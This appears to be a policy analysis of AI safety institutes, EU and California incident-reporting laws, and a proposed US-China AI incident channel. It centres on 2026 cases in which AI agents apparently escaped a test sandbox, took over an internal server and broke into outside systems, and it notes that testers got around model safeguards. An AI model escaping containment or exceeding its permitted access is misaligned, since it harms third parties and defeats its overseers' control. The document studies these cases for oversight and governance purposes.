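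The US withdrew its request in October. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* cites an 11 October Telegraph report that developers could again give Britain early access. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that these included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

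The institute has continued to publish. On 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated cyberattack. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, staff had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in just over five hours. Foreign governments can assess that result for themselves, which they cannot do with anything CAISI has learned about an American model since June.

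### The international network

In November 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, calls the network one of the most tangible results of the international AI summits.

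The network's main activity is joint testing, which combines two of the measures from the 2023 workshop, collaborative red teaming and the sharing of evaluations. Several institutes run the same tests on the same model, compare their scores and look for the cause of any differences, such as a translation, a setting or the way someone marked the answers. If they agree on a method, one government can later rely on another's results without repeating the tests.

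The American and British institutes had worked together more closely before the network's first exercise. In 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later OpenAI's o1, before release. Each ran its own tests of the Claude model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and of the safeguards meant to stop it from giving dangerous help. Both found that testers could usually get around the safeguards, which is stronger evidence than either institute's result alone.

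The network's three exercises have been more modest:

- In November 2024 members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on whether it invented facts that were missing from a supplied text, and on its command of several languages. It was a pilot, and its main lesson was that small differences in method can change the scores.
- The second exercise, in early 2025, covered two open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Testers used more than 6,000 translated prompts about matters such as privacy and violent crime. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and so did the reliability of using another AI model to mark the answers.
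- Later in 2025 members turned to AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. They concentrated on how to run such tests and drew few conclusions about the models.

The United States is not listed as a participant in the second and third exercises. China has never been a member of the network. Its nearest equivalent to the national institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a group of existing institutions that does no testing of its own, although several of its members do. According to Asia Society, American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers. Kenya was the network's only founding member from Africa, and Latin America had none. An Atlantic Council article on the UN's first dialogue on AI governance argues that evaluation methods from a handful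 of countries do not always capture how systems behave elsewhere, and proposes regional networks that feed into shared standards.

The network builds confidence mostly among governments that already trust one another. Joint testing would be more useful between rivals, and open-weight models make it feasible. Chinese and American testers could each download the same model, run an agreed set of questions on it at home, and exchange scores. Neither side would have to hand over a secret model. Chinese researchers say that proper assessment needs access to such models, a request that US officials find suspicious. The exercise would miss the most capable models, and the harder tests in biology and hacking are themselves sensitive. But each side could still learn whether the other's testers are competent and honest before anything important depended on it. The same testers could later advise the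 officials at either end of a crisis hotline.

### Would a statute help?

Companies talk openly to CAISI partly because it cannot punish them. But without a legal mandate, CAISI also has little legal basis for objecting when the White House changes its director or its publishing rules. One commerce secretary renamed and redirected the centre with an announcement, and another could close it the same way.

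MeriTalk reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to make CAISI permanent within NIST. Permanence alone would change little, since the National AI Initiative Office lost its influence despite having a statute. A useful law would need to address what went wrong in 2026. It could give the director a fixed term, match the budget to the work, and require CAISI to publish results unless an official gave written reasons for secrecy. It could also protect incident reports. Federal law already protects trade secrets that a company supplies under a formal cooperative research agreement, but a report of an agent breaking into someone else's computers may contain few trade secrets and could be used as evidence.

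The strongest objection is that a statutory CAISI might start to look like a regulator, in which case engineers who now call a tester directly would go through their lawyers instead. Congress could reduce that risk by leaving enforcement to other agencies, but the centre's reports would then remain voluntary. That would be a reasonable trade-off for a body that depends mainly on access, though it would leave the gap between expertise and authority open. Britain has not closed that gap either. Its technology secretary promised in November 2024 to turn the institute into an arm's-length body by law, but the government had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025.

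The institutes compare as follows on the seven questions. These are judgements as of early December 2026.

| Question | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | International network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | High, with few people | High, with many more people | Whatever its members lend |
| Authority | None over companies | None over companies | None |
| Access | Five large developers, by agreement | Similar, if Washington does not object | Mostly models that anyone can download |
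| Independence | Low since June 2026 | Fair | Fair |
| Reach | US developers and security agencies | US developers, British government, allies | Allies, without China |
| Confidentiality | Good record on software flaws, no special shield for incident reports | Good record, same gap | Little tested |
| Continuity | Weak | Fair | Depends on members' interest |

### The institutes and the 2026 break-ins

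CAISI could have been most useful before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. What OpenAI's team noticed in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, was probably already reportable under the definitions in the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Someone who runs hacking tests for a living might have read a report and asked why the agents still had a way out, and could have connected that report with Hugging Face's announcement in July.

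None of that was available in July. The guidance did not exist, and CAISI's director resigned on the day OpenAI found the stolen credentials. Even now, notifying the government is one of ten voluntary practices. Developers set their own criteria for how serious an incident is, and the agencies list a common severity score as future work. A company could therefore still leave out an alert like OpenAI's in June.

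The institutes also run risky tests themselves. Zero Energy gave models a simulated company to attack with none of the usual safeguards, much as OpenAI's test did. If an agent escaped from a government laboratory, the institute that others expected to report to would be reporting on its own incident.

If OpenAI had told CAISI or the British institute about the Medicare break-in as soon as it recorded it, someone there could have called colleagues in Australia, a founding member of the network, and the news would have bypassed the public inbox. But members set up the network to compare tests, so the call would have depended on personal initiative. An American official would probably also have wanted permission first, at a time when the White House was about to ask companies to keep new models from British testers.

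## Regulators that receive incident reports by law: the EU AI Office and California

Companies report failures to CAISI or the British institute voluntarily. The European Union and California require the largest developers to report some failures and can fine those that don't. These requirements are not confidence-building measures in themselves, because they are mandatory and the reports go to a regulator, not to a rival state. But governments can only share information about incidents they know of, and reporting laws are one way to learn of them. Both laws were in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU, but California's law did not require a report.

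### The European duty

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable foundation models. Article 55(1)(c) (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) requires these companies to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible remedies, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025.

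The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Industry has complained that the Act leaves many of these terms vague. Credential theft at a software company doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

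A Code of Practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply, replaces "undue delay" with fixed periods. The clock starts when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own files out of the company;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

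The company then updates its report at least every four weeks and files a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these deadlines, and Meta refused to sign. Article 55 still covers Meta's most capable models, but Meta isn't bound by the Code's deadlines.

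The Code also covers near misses, which do not appear in the Act. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that signatories must reassess their safety plans when near misses suggest that a risk has become unacceptable. They do not have to report each near miss to the AI Office, so a company could keep an alert like OpenAI's in June internal.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the company to withdraw the model from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

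The AI Office has few people to do this work. The Next Web put the unit that holds the new powers at 36 staff, and incident reports are only part of their job. On 29 August they sent their first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

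The Office's legal powers have already given it more access than CAISI has. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission found the two companies' voluntary accounts of their break-ins insufficient and demanded more detail. CAISI would have had to accept what the companies gave it. The Office still relies on the companies to define many of its terms, though. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers largely decide what counts as "safe" and when they have tested enough, and that nobody requires them to disclose those decisions. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

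### California's narrower law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the act covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on those earning over $500 million a year. Covered developers report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's disaster response.

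The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a death or injury results;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a model deceives its developer in order to escape controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

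The California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

According to the statute text reproduced by Counsel Stack, an incident report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. Members of the public can file reports too, so a victim such as Hugging Face does not have to wait for the developer. The largest developers must also send the office confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

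The emergency office had to build this system from nothing. Early in 2026 it had published contact details but no official reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. It has since hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. That report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists how to sort incident information as one of the early choices that will shape the system for years.

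Nobody outside the two offices knows how many reports they have received. The Commission has confirmed individual filings without publishing a total. The first yearly report from California's emergency office is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that this report will go to the governor and legislature in anonymised form. Anonymising it protects companies, but readers may be unable to tell which developer had a problem or whom it affected.

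### New York and the threat of a federal override

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report and puts the new oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. That department already receives reports of cyberattacks from banks and has examiners who know how to follow up. Unlike an emergency office, it is also known to companies for imposing large fines.

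Federal politicians have tried to block state AI laws. Semafor's *California governor Gavin Newsom seeks AI guardrails* (June 2025) described a Republican proposal to ban state AI regulation for ten years. The Senate struck it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. SB 53 was still in force a year later. If a court or Congress overturned the state laws before Congress passed its own reporting requirement, American developers would have to report incidents in Europe but not in the United States.

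### The 2026 break-ins under both laws

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. Its reporting deadlines under the two laws are easy to calculate, but it is harder to determine whether either law applied.

| | EU AI Office | California Office of Emergency Services |
|---|---|---|
| Was a Hugging Face report due? | Probably, though lawyers disagree | No |
| Deadline counted from 20 July | 25 July, under the Code | 4 August, if the law had applied |
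| Was a Medicare portal report due? | Doubtful | No |
| Deadline counted from 12 August | 17 August, if a serious cybersecurity breach | 27 August, if the law had applied |

OpenAI notified the European Commission before the deadline. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official who said that both companies had informed Brussels before the incidents became public. OpenAI published its notice on 21 July, and the Commission seems to have learned of the incident about a day earlier. The Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for failing to report, because its enforcement powers were still two weeks away.

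It is unclear whether the AI Act applied, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased. Hardwareluxx reports that specialists therefore think the Act did not apply, but a Commission official replied that it can apply if a model breaks out of its test and affects the EU market. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's break-in was reportable but that future break-ins may not be.

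California's position was clearer. State officials said that the incident fell below the law's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

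Starting the reporting period earlier would have mattered more than widening the definition. If OpenAI had treated the takeover of its internal service, which it found on 5 July, as a serious cybersecurity breach, its first European report would have been due on 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, after the damage was done. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that a takeover of its own server harmed no one else. Even a report filed on 10 July would have given the AI Office only one day to understand it and call someone.

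In the Medicare case, a report to the AI Office by 17 August would have come more than three weeks before OpenAI emailed Australia. But the harm happened outside the EU, the agent took mostly aggregate statistics, and no rule would have obliged the AI Office to tell the Australian government. The Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. SB 53 lets California's office forward reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments.

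OpenAI appears to interpret the European reporting duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that the company had filed a report on Hugging Face but none on RubyGems, an online software registry that its agents had used in May. Independent researchers had made the RubyGems episode public a week earlier. They said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this. Accounts conflict on a third incident, in which agents turned a German-language wiki into a message board. Hennis wrote that OpenAI had reported it, while Euractiv wrote that it had not. Euractiv had been questioning the Commission directly, so its version seems more likely to be correct.

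### How the two regulators compare

The ratings below are judgements as of early December 2026.

| Question | EU AI Office | California Office of Emergency Services |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Fair, with few people | Thin, though it has begun hiring |
| Authority | High: documents, evaluations, withdrawals, fines | Moderate: compulsory reports, with penalties through the attorney general |
| Access | By legal demand | Short reports and quarterly summaries |
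| Independence | High | Fair |
| Reach | 27 countries and any developer selling there | The main US developers and US agencies |
| Confidentiality | Secrecy rules, but the recipient can also impose fines | Exempt from public records requests, open to other agencies |
| Continuity | High | Good, unless Washington overrides the law |

California's independence is hard to judge because the state earns so much from the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Even so, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November.

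### Does compulsion make companies less candid?

Confidence-building depends on people volunteering embarrassing facts. The argument against compulsory reporting is that it encourages companies to withhold them. Once a report can lead to a fine, lawyers draft it, and they have good reason to read each definition as narrowly as possible and disclose only the required minimum.

California's lawsuit gives this argument some support. Bonta's office said that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly, and An Ninh Thủ Đô's Vietnamese-language *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* puts the public total at 27. The admission then became a headline allegation against OpenAI, and lawyers at other developers will have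 noticed. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint also says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and blog posts. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively, and no court has tested the allegations.

Supporters of mandatory reporting reply that a government cannot warn another about an incident it never hears of. In July, KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and pointed out that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not mean they had none. Independent researchers, not OpenAI, disclosed the RubyGems incident, four months after it happened. If more than 50 losses of control at one company were not public, governments sharing reports voluntarily would have had a badly incomplete list. Mandatory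 reporting also protects companies that disclose failures from being the only ones to get bad press.

The reply is stronger, partly because the lawsuit is weak evidence against reporting laws. Bonta sued under California's rules on unfair competition and public nuisance, which applied to OpenAI regardless of SB 53. They would apply equally to a company that had reported to a voluntary scheme, so making reports voluntary does not remove the legal risk. Companies that report voluntarily can also face demands from officials who have been told too little. In August, 15 states joined in demanding information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office.

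OpenAI now wants a wider duty. In 2024 it opposed SB 53's predecessor, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026 the company asked the state to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation, specifically conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That description closely fits the Hugging Face incident, but it would probably not cover the agents' internal takeover on 5 July, which was the more useful warning.

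### Protecting the reports

Neither law offers much protection to a company that reports honestly. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing the form the Commission published in November 2025 does not amount to an admission of wrongdoing, and the Code contains the same assurance. This stops an opponent from treating the filing as a confession, but the facts in it remain available to the office that can impose the fine. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests but does not promise that the attorney general won't use them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences, if any, the reports will have.

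GovAI's September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, proposes a trial of "safe harbor arrangements", which would legally protect companies that report early and candidly. It also proposes extending compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of the serious ones. Without legal protection, a wider duty to report would give companies more reasons to argue about definitions, and companies that prefer silence would not report unless required to. Aviation has both compulsory reports of accidents and a confidential voluntary channel for lesser mistakes.

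California may widen its incident-reporting duty first. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), would expand incident reporting, set state safety standards with independent testing, and let the state order the emergency shutdown of a model. An office that could order shutdowns would receive more alarming reports than the present one, and companies would have more to lose by sending them.

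A 2022 law passed by Congress directs operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyberattacks to CISA within 72 hours, and bars courts from admitting those reports as evidence. The bar does not cover the company's underlying logs, so a victim could still sue and a prosecutor could still investigate. A similar law for AI would let OpenAI describe its 5 July discovery frankly without giving Bonta a report he could use as evidence in court, and Hugging Face could still sue for the damage.

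## A US-China channel for AI incidents

Reporting laws let a government learn what has gone wrong at the companies it regulates, but it needs a separate channel to warn a rival government. The United States and China agreed to create one in September 2026. They also began a series of meetings on AI risk, where they could decide what the channel is for. By early December they had held at least one of these meetings but had not announced that the channel was working.

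### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The US and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China's Foreign Ministry led a delegation that included the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and AI. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and no second round followed. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping went further and agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

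Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the idea. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that China's Foreign Ministry then announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks. According to the Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he believed there would be no such talks if China were winning the technology race.

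The talks took four months to start. On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called part of that meeting the first AI dialogue and placed it under the two countries' existing trade consultations. The next day Bessent told CNBC the two sides had agreed on an "incident line". *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* quotes his plan to agree on the leading dangers, "whether it's uncontrollable agents, whether it's non-state actors".

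Two days before the New York meeting, CNN reported a near miss that had happened in the spring, during the American military operation against Iran. A US military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the analyst's report wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary that retells the CNN story, says aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the boarding. Neither government has publicly connected the ship with the incident line, though the Huxiu commentator thinks the dates suggest a link.

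### What the two governments have published

Both governments announced the agreement at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington on 25 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two texts, which nearly match. The White House wrote that the countries had "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and would next meet "by November 2026", and it promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council wrote that they agreed "on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and it promised a channel for "AI incidents".

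The different names matter little as long as both refer to the same technology. A larger difference is between the two governments' accounts of what the presidents discussed. War on the Rocks (2026) quotes a Chinese readout according to which the two countries can work together against misuse of AI and must keep the technology under human control. The American text it quotes covers only the dialogue and the channel. In a dispute over what the presidents had agreed, Beijing could cite a broader text.

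Bessent gave more detail in New York on 10 November, describing a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, and exchanges on how to test advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also warned against "illusions about the differences" between the two countries.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for closer coordination against AI's safety risks. Bessent announced a more specific result once he was home. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that humans should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should start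 without a person involved. The second promise is much narrower, since armed forces make thousands of decisions that are not major operations. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement appeared in none of the statements released after the talks, so there is no written text to show which he meant.

The officials' own round was due on 27 November, again under the trade consultations, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. By 5 December neither government appears to have published an outcome, or even confirmed that the round took place. The public record on the channel is therefore short:

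- Hosts: neither government has named an office to run its end. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, which is a different job from answering an alert at night.
- Triggers: Bessent has said "serious incidents" and listed some dangers. Neither side has published a threshold.
- Procedures: there is no published form, deadline or rule on who must reply. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) made the same complaint about staffing and follow-up on 17 November.

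Specialists interviewed by VOA before the Shenzhen summit disagreed about the threshold. Paul Triolo, a China consultant, expected the trigger to be an AI agent that gets into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. The Huxiu commentator adds that Beijing will not let Washington alone decide what counts as a serious threat.

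### Treasury or the State Department

Elmgren and Koh, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggest hosts other than the officials now in charge. The State Department would lead on the American side, with technical staff from CAISI. Its counterpart would be China's Foreign Ministry, with help from the relevant parts of the CAC. Each side would then have both diplomats who know how to handle a sensitive message and people who can understand it, which is one way around the split between expertise and authority among American agencies.

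The CAC has more legal power than CAISI. It issues AI rules and runs the security assessments that models undergo before release, so it can demand answers from Chinese developers, while CAISI can only ask American ones. The CAC is also close enough to China's top leaders that an alert need not pass through several ministries, so Elmgren and Koh consider letting it lead. One drawback is that it is both a Communist Party organ and a state body. They advise using only its state identity, but American companies might doubt that this distinction protects their information.

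The case for the Treasury is that it got the agreement. Ifeng's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), a Chinese article relaying the interview, reports that a senior American official told Axios it "made sense" for the Treasury to lead because Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, run China policy. Bessent has Trump's confidence, deals regularly with AI companies and had helped repair relations between Anthropic and the White House. He Lifeng outranks any official the Foreign Ministry would normally send to technical talks. A State Department team with better procedures but no access to either president might have failed to get an agreement, as happened in Geneva.

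But the arrangement ties the incident channel to the trade dispute. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced AI chips. *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg article in Mint, reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. China's Commerce Ministry, which manages the trade consultations, threatened to retaliate. The departments on either side of the AI dialogue were thus the main opponents in that week's chip dispute. Elmgren and Koh's chief worry about Beijing is that it will demand concessions in return for taking part, and a channel inside trade talks makes that easy.

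Moving the channel to State would help only partly. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that State also helped draft the restrictions. But State's career staff can keep sending routine messages while their political superiors argue, as they have with Moscow. It makes sense for Bessent and He to finish negotiating the channel and then give it to people whose full-time job is to run it.

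### What the proposed channel would do

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system fails, misbehaves or falls into the wrong hands, endangering life or property enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. A model that slowly gets worse does not count. The channel would cover shared risks, including loss of control, theft of a model by criminals and accidental cross-border effects. It would be voluntary, and the two governments would also use it for ordinary messages to keep staff in practice.

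Elmgren and Koh propose a three-tier framework for deciding when officials use the channel and how they handle each case. It builds on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. The Forum is an association of AI developers. Elmgren and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" sounds like a regulatory duty. Officials would exchange technical facts about incidents and leave accusations, intelligence and arguments over AI policy to other channels.

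That last limit may be hard to keep. Engineers at a Chinese company who found hundreds of agents in their systems, all coming from American servers, would first want to know whether the US government had sent them. Any useful reply has to address who was responsible. The limit would work better if it barred accusations but let one government ask whether the other recognised an event.

The institute's companion report proposes the standing meetings that would support such a channel. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, give the meetings four functions:

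1. to agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
2. to share information routinely on risks, incidents and each country's own rules;
3. to set the procedures for notifying each other of an incident;
4. to consult afterwards and review what happened.

A coordinating group would run the dialogue, and the two sides would add subgroups in phases, bringing in technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists from both the military and the civilian side. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones. The September agreement covers the second function and promises the third. Bessent's plan to agree on the leading dangers would be a start on the first, and neither government has mentioned reviews.

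Reviews may be the most valuable of the four. After the OpenAI break-ins, outsiders needed weeks to establish when the company first had a warning. A rival government would be less patient with such a delay than a customer would.

### What earlier hotlines show about hosting

Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, after diplomatic messages had travelled too slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. It carried text, which left less room for mishearing, and operators at each end tested it every hour. According to War on the Rocks, American presidents used it to prevent miscalculation during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, so the first Soviet message in June 1967 reached the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, before it reached President Lyndon Johnson. A hotline can work even if it is hosted outside the leader's office, provided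 its operators know whom to alert.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are the closest model for an AI channel. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create them in 1987. They put one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet Ministry of Defence, so the two ends do not need matching ministries. A State Department official directs the American centre, and the deputy is an active-duty senior military officer, traditionally from the Air Force. Elmgren and Koh suggest copying this arrangement in an AI centre, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI.

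In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the work of their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres to cyber incidents. Three years later the Obama administration used the crisis links to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The warning got through, but it is harder to show whether it changed Russian behaviour. The centres also benefited from arms control treaties, which required a steady flow of notifications and gave the staff work every day. The last of the big nuclear treaties, New START, expired in February 2026. No AI treaty requires such notifications, so the United States and China would have to choose to send each other routine messages.

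China's record with the United States is worse. Elmgren and Koh list the failures:

- American calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001.
- The Defense Telephone Link, a line between the two militaries, sat idle when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again during the balloon crisis of February 2023. A caller must request a conversation on it 48 hours ahead.

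Elmgren and Koh conclude that civilian agencies should host the AI channel, because political shocks disrupt military contacts first. The evidence supports a weaker version of this claim, since non-military channels have failed too. The line that failed in 1999 and 2001 connected national leaders, and after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, Beijing also suspended climate talks, which civilians ran. In each crisis, Chinese officials were angry with Washington and saw an advantage in staying silent. They would react the same way to an American AI agent loose in a Chinese network. A written notice would be more reliable in such a crisis than a call, whichever ministry received it, because it would arrive even if nobody answered the phone.

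Godek and Elmgren model their dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers from both sides meet to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. They say such arrangements last because the meetings are regular and the subject is narrow. China cancelled the maritime meetings too in August 2022 but resumed them in 2024. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports a session in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, two weeks after a separate group on crisis communications met in Washington. The maritime talks show that a narrow forum can resume after a political break, which the Geneva talks never did. They are a poor model for responding quickly, because officers usually meet long after an encounter.

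The cargo ship incident weakens the case for putting civilians in sole charge. Had the boarding gone ahead, the US armed forces would have been the first Americans to learn of the mistake, and a military line should have been the fastest way to explain it to Beijing. The Defense Telephone Link required two days' notice, so it could not have served this purpose. If a civilian centre had a senior officer on its staff, as the nuclear centre does, the Pentagon would at least have had someone to call.

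### Can a government report what it does not know?

Triolo objects that before either government can warn the other, it needs a domestic system that makes its big AI companies report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on a threshold. The United States has only part of such a system. The White House demands immediate disclosure but sets no penalty for companies that don't comply, and the state laws cover few incidents. Since 2025, China's emergency response plan has listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and the CAC requires network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours. Those cyber rules are better suited to companies that have been attacked than to developers whose own agents have attacked someone else.

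Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting is underdeveloped in both countries but argue for starting on a channel anyway, because negotiating one takes time, AI is advancing quickly, and a voluntary line costs little. Negotiations have indeed been slow. Seven months of talks at the highest level since the Beijing summit have not produced the name of a single duty office. A government that waited for a finished domestic reporting system would start the same slow negotiations later, perhaps in the middle of a crisis.

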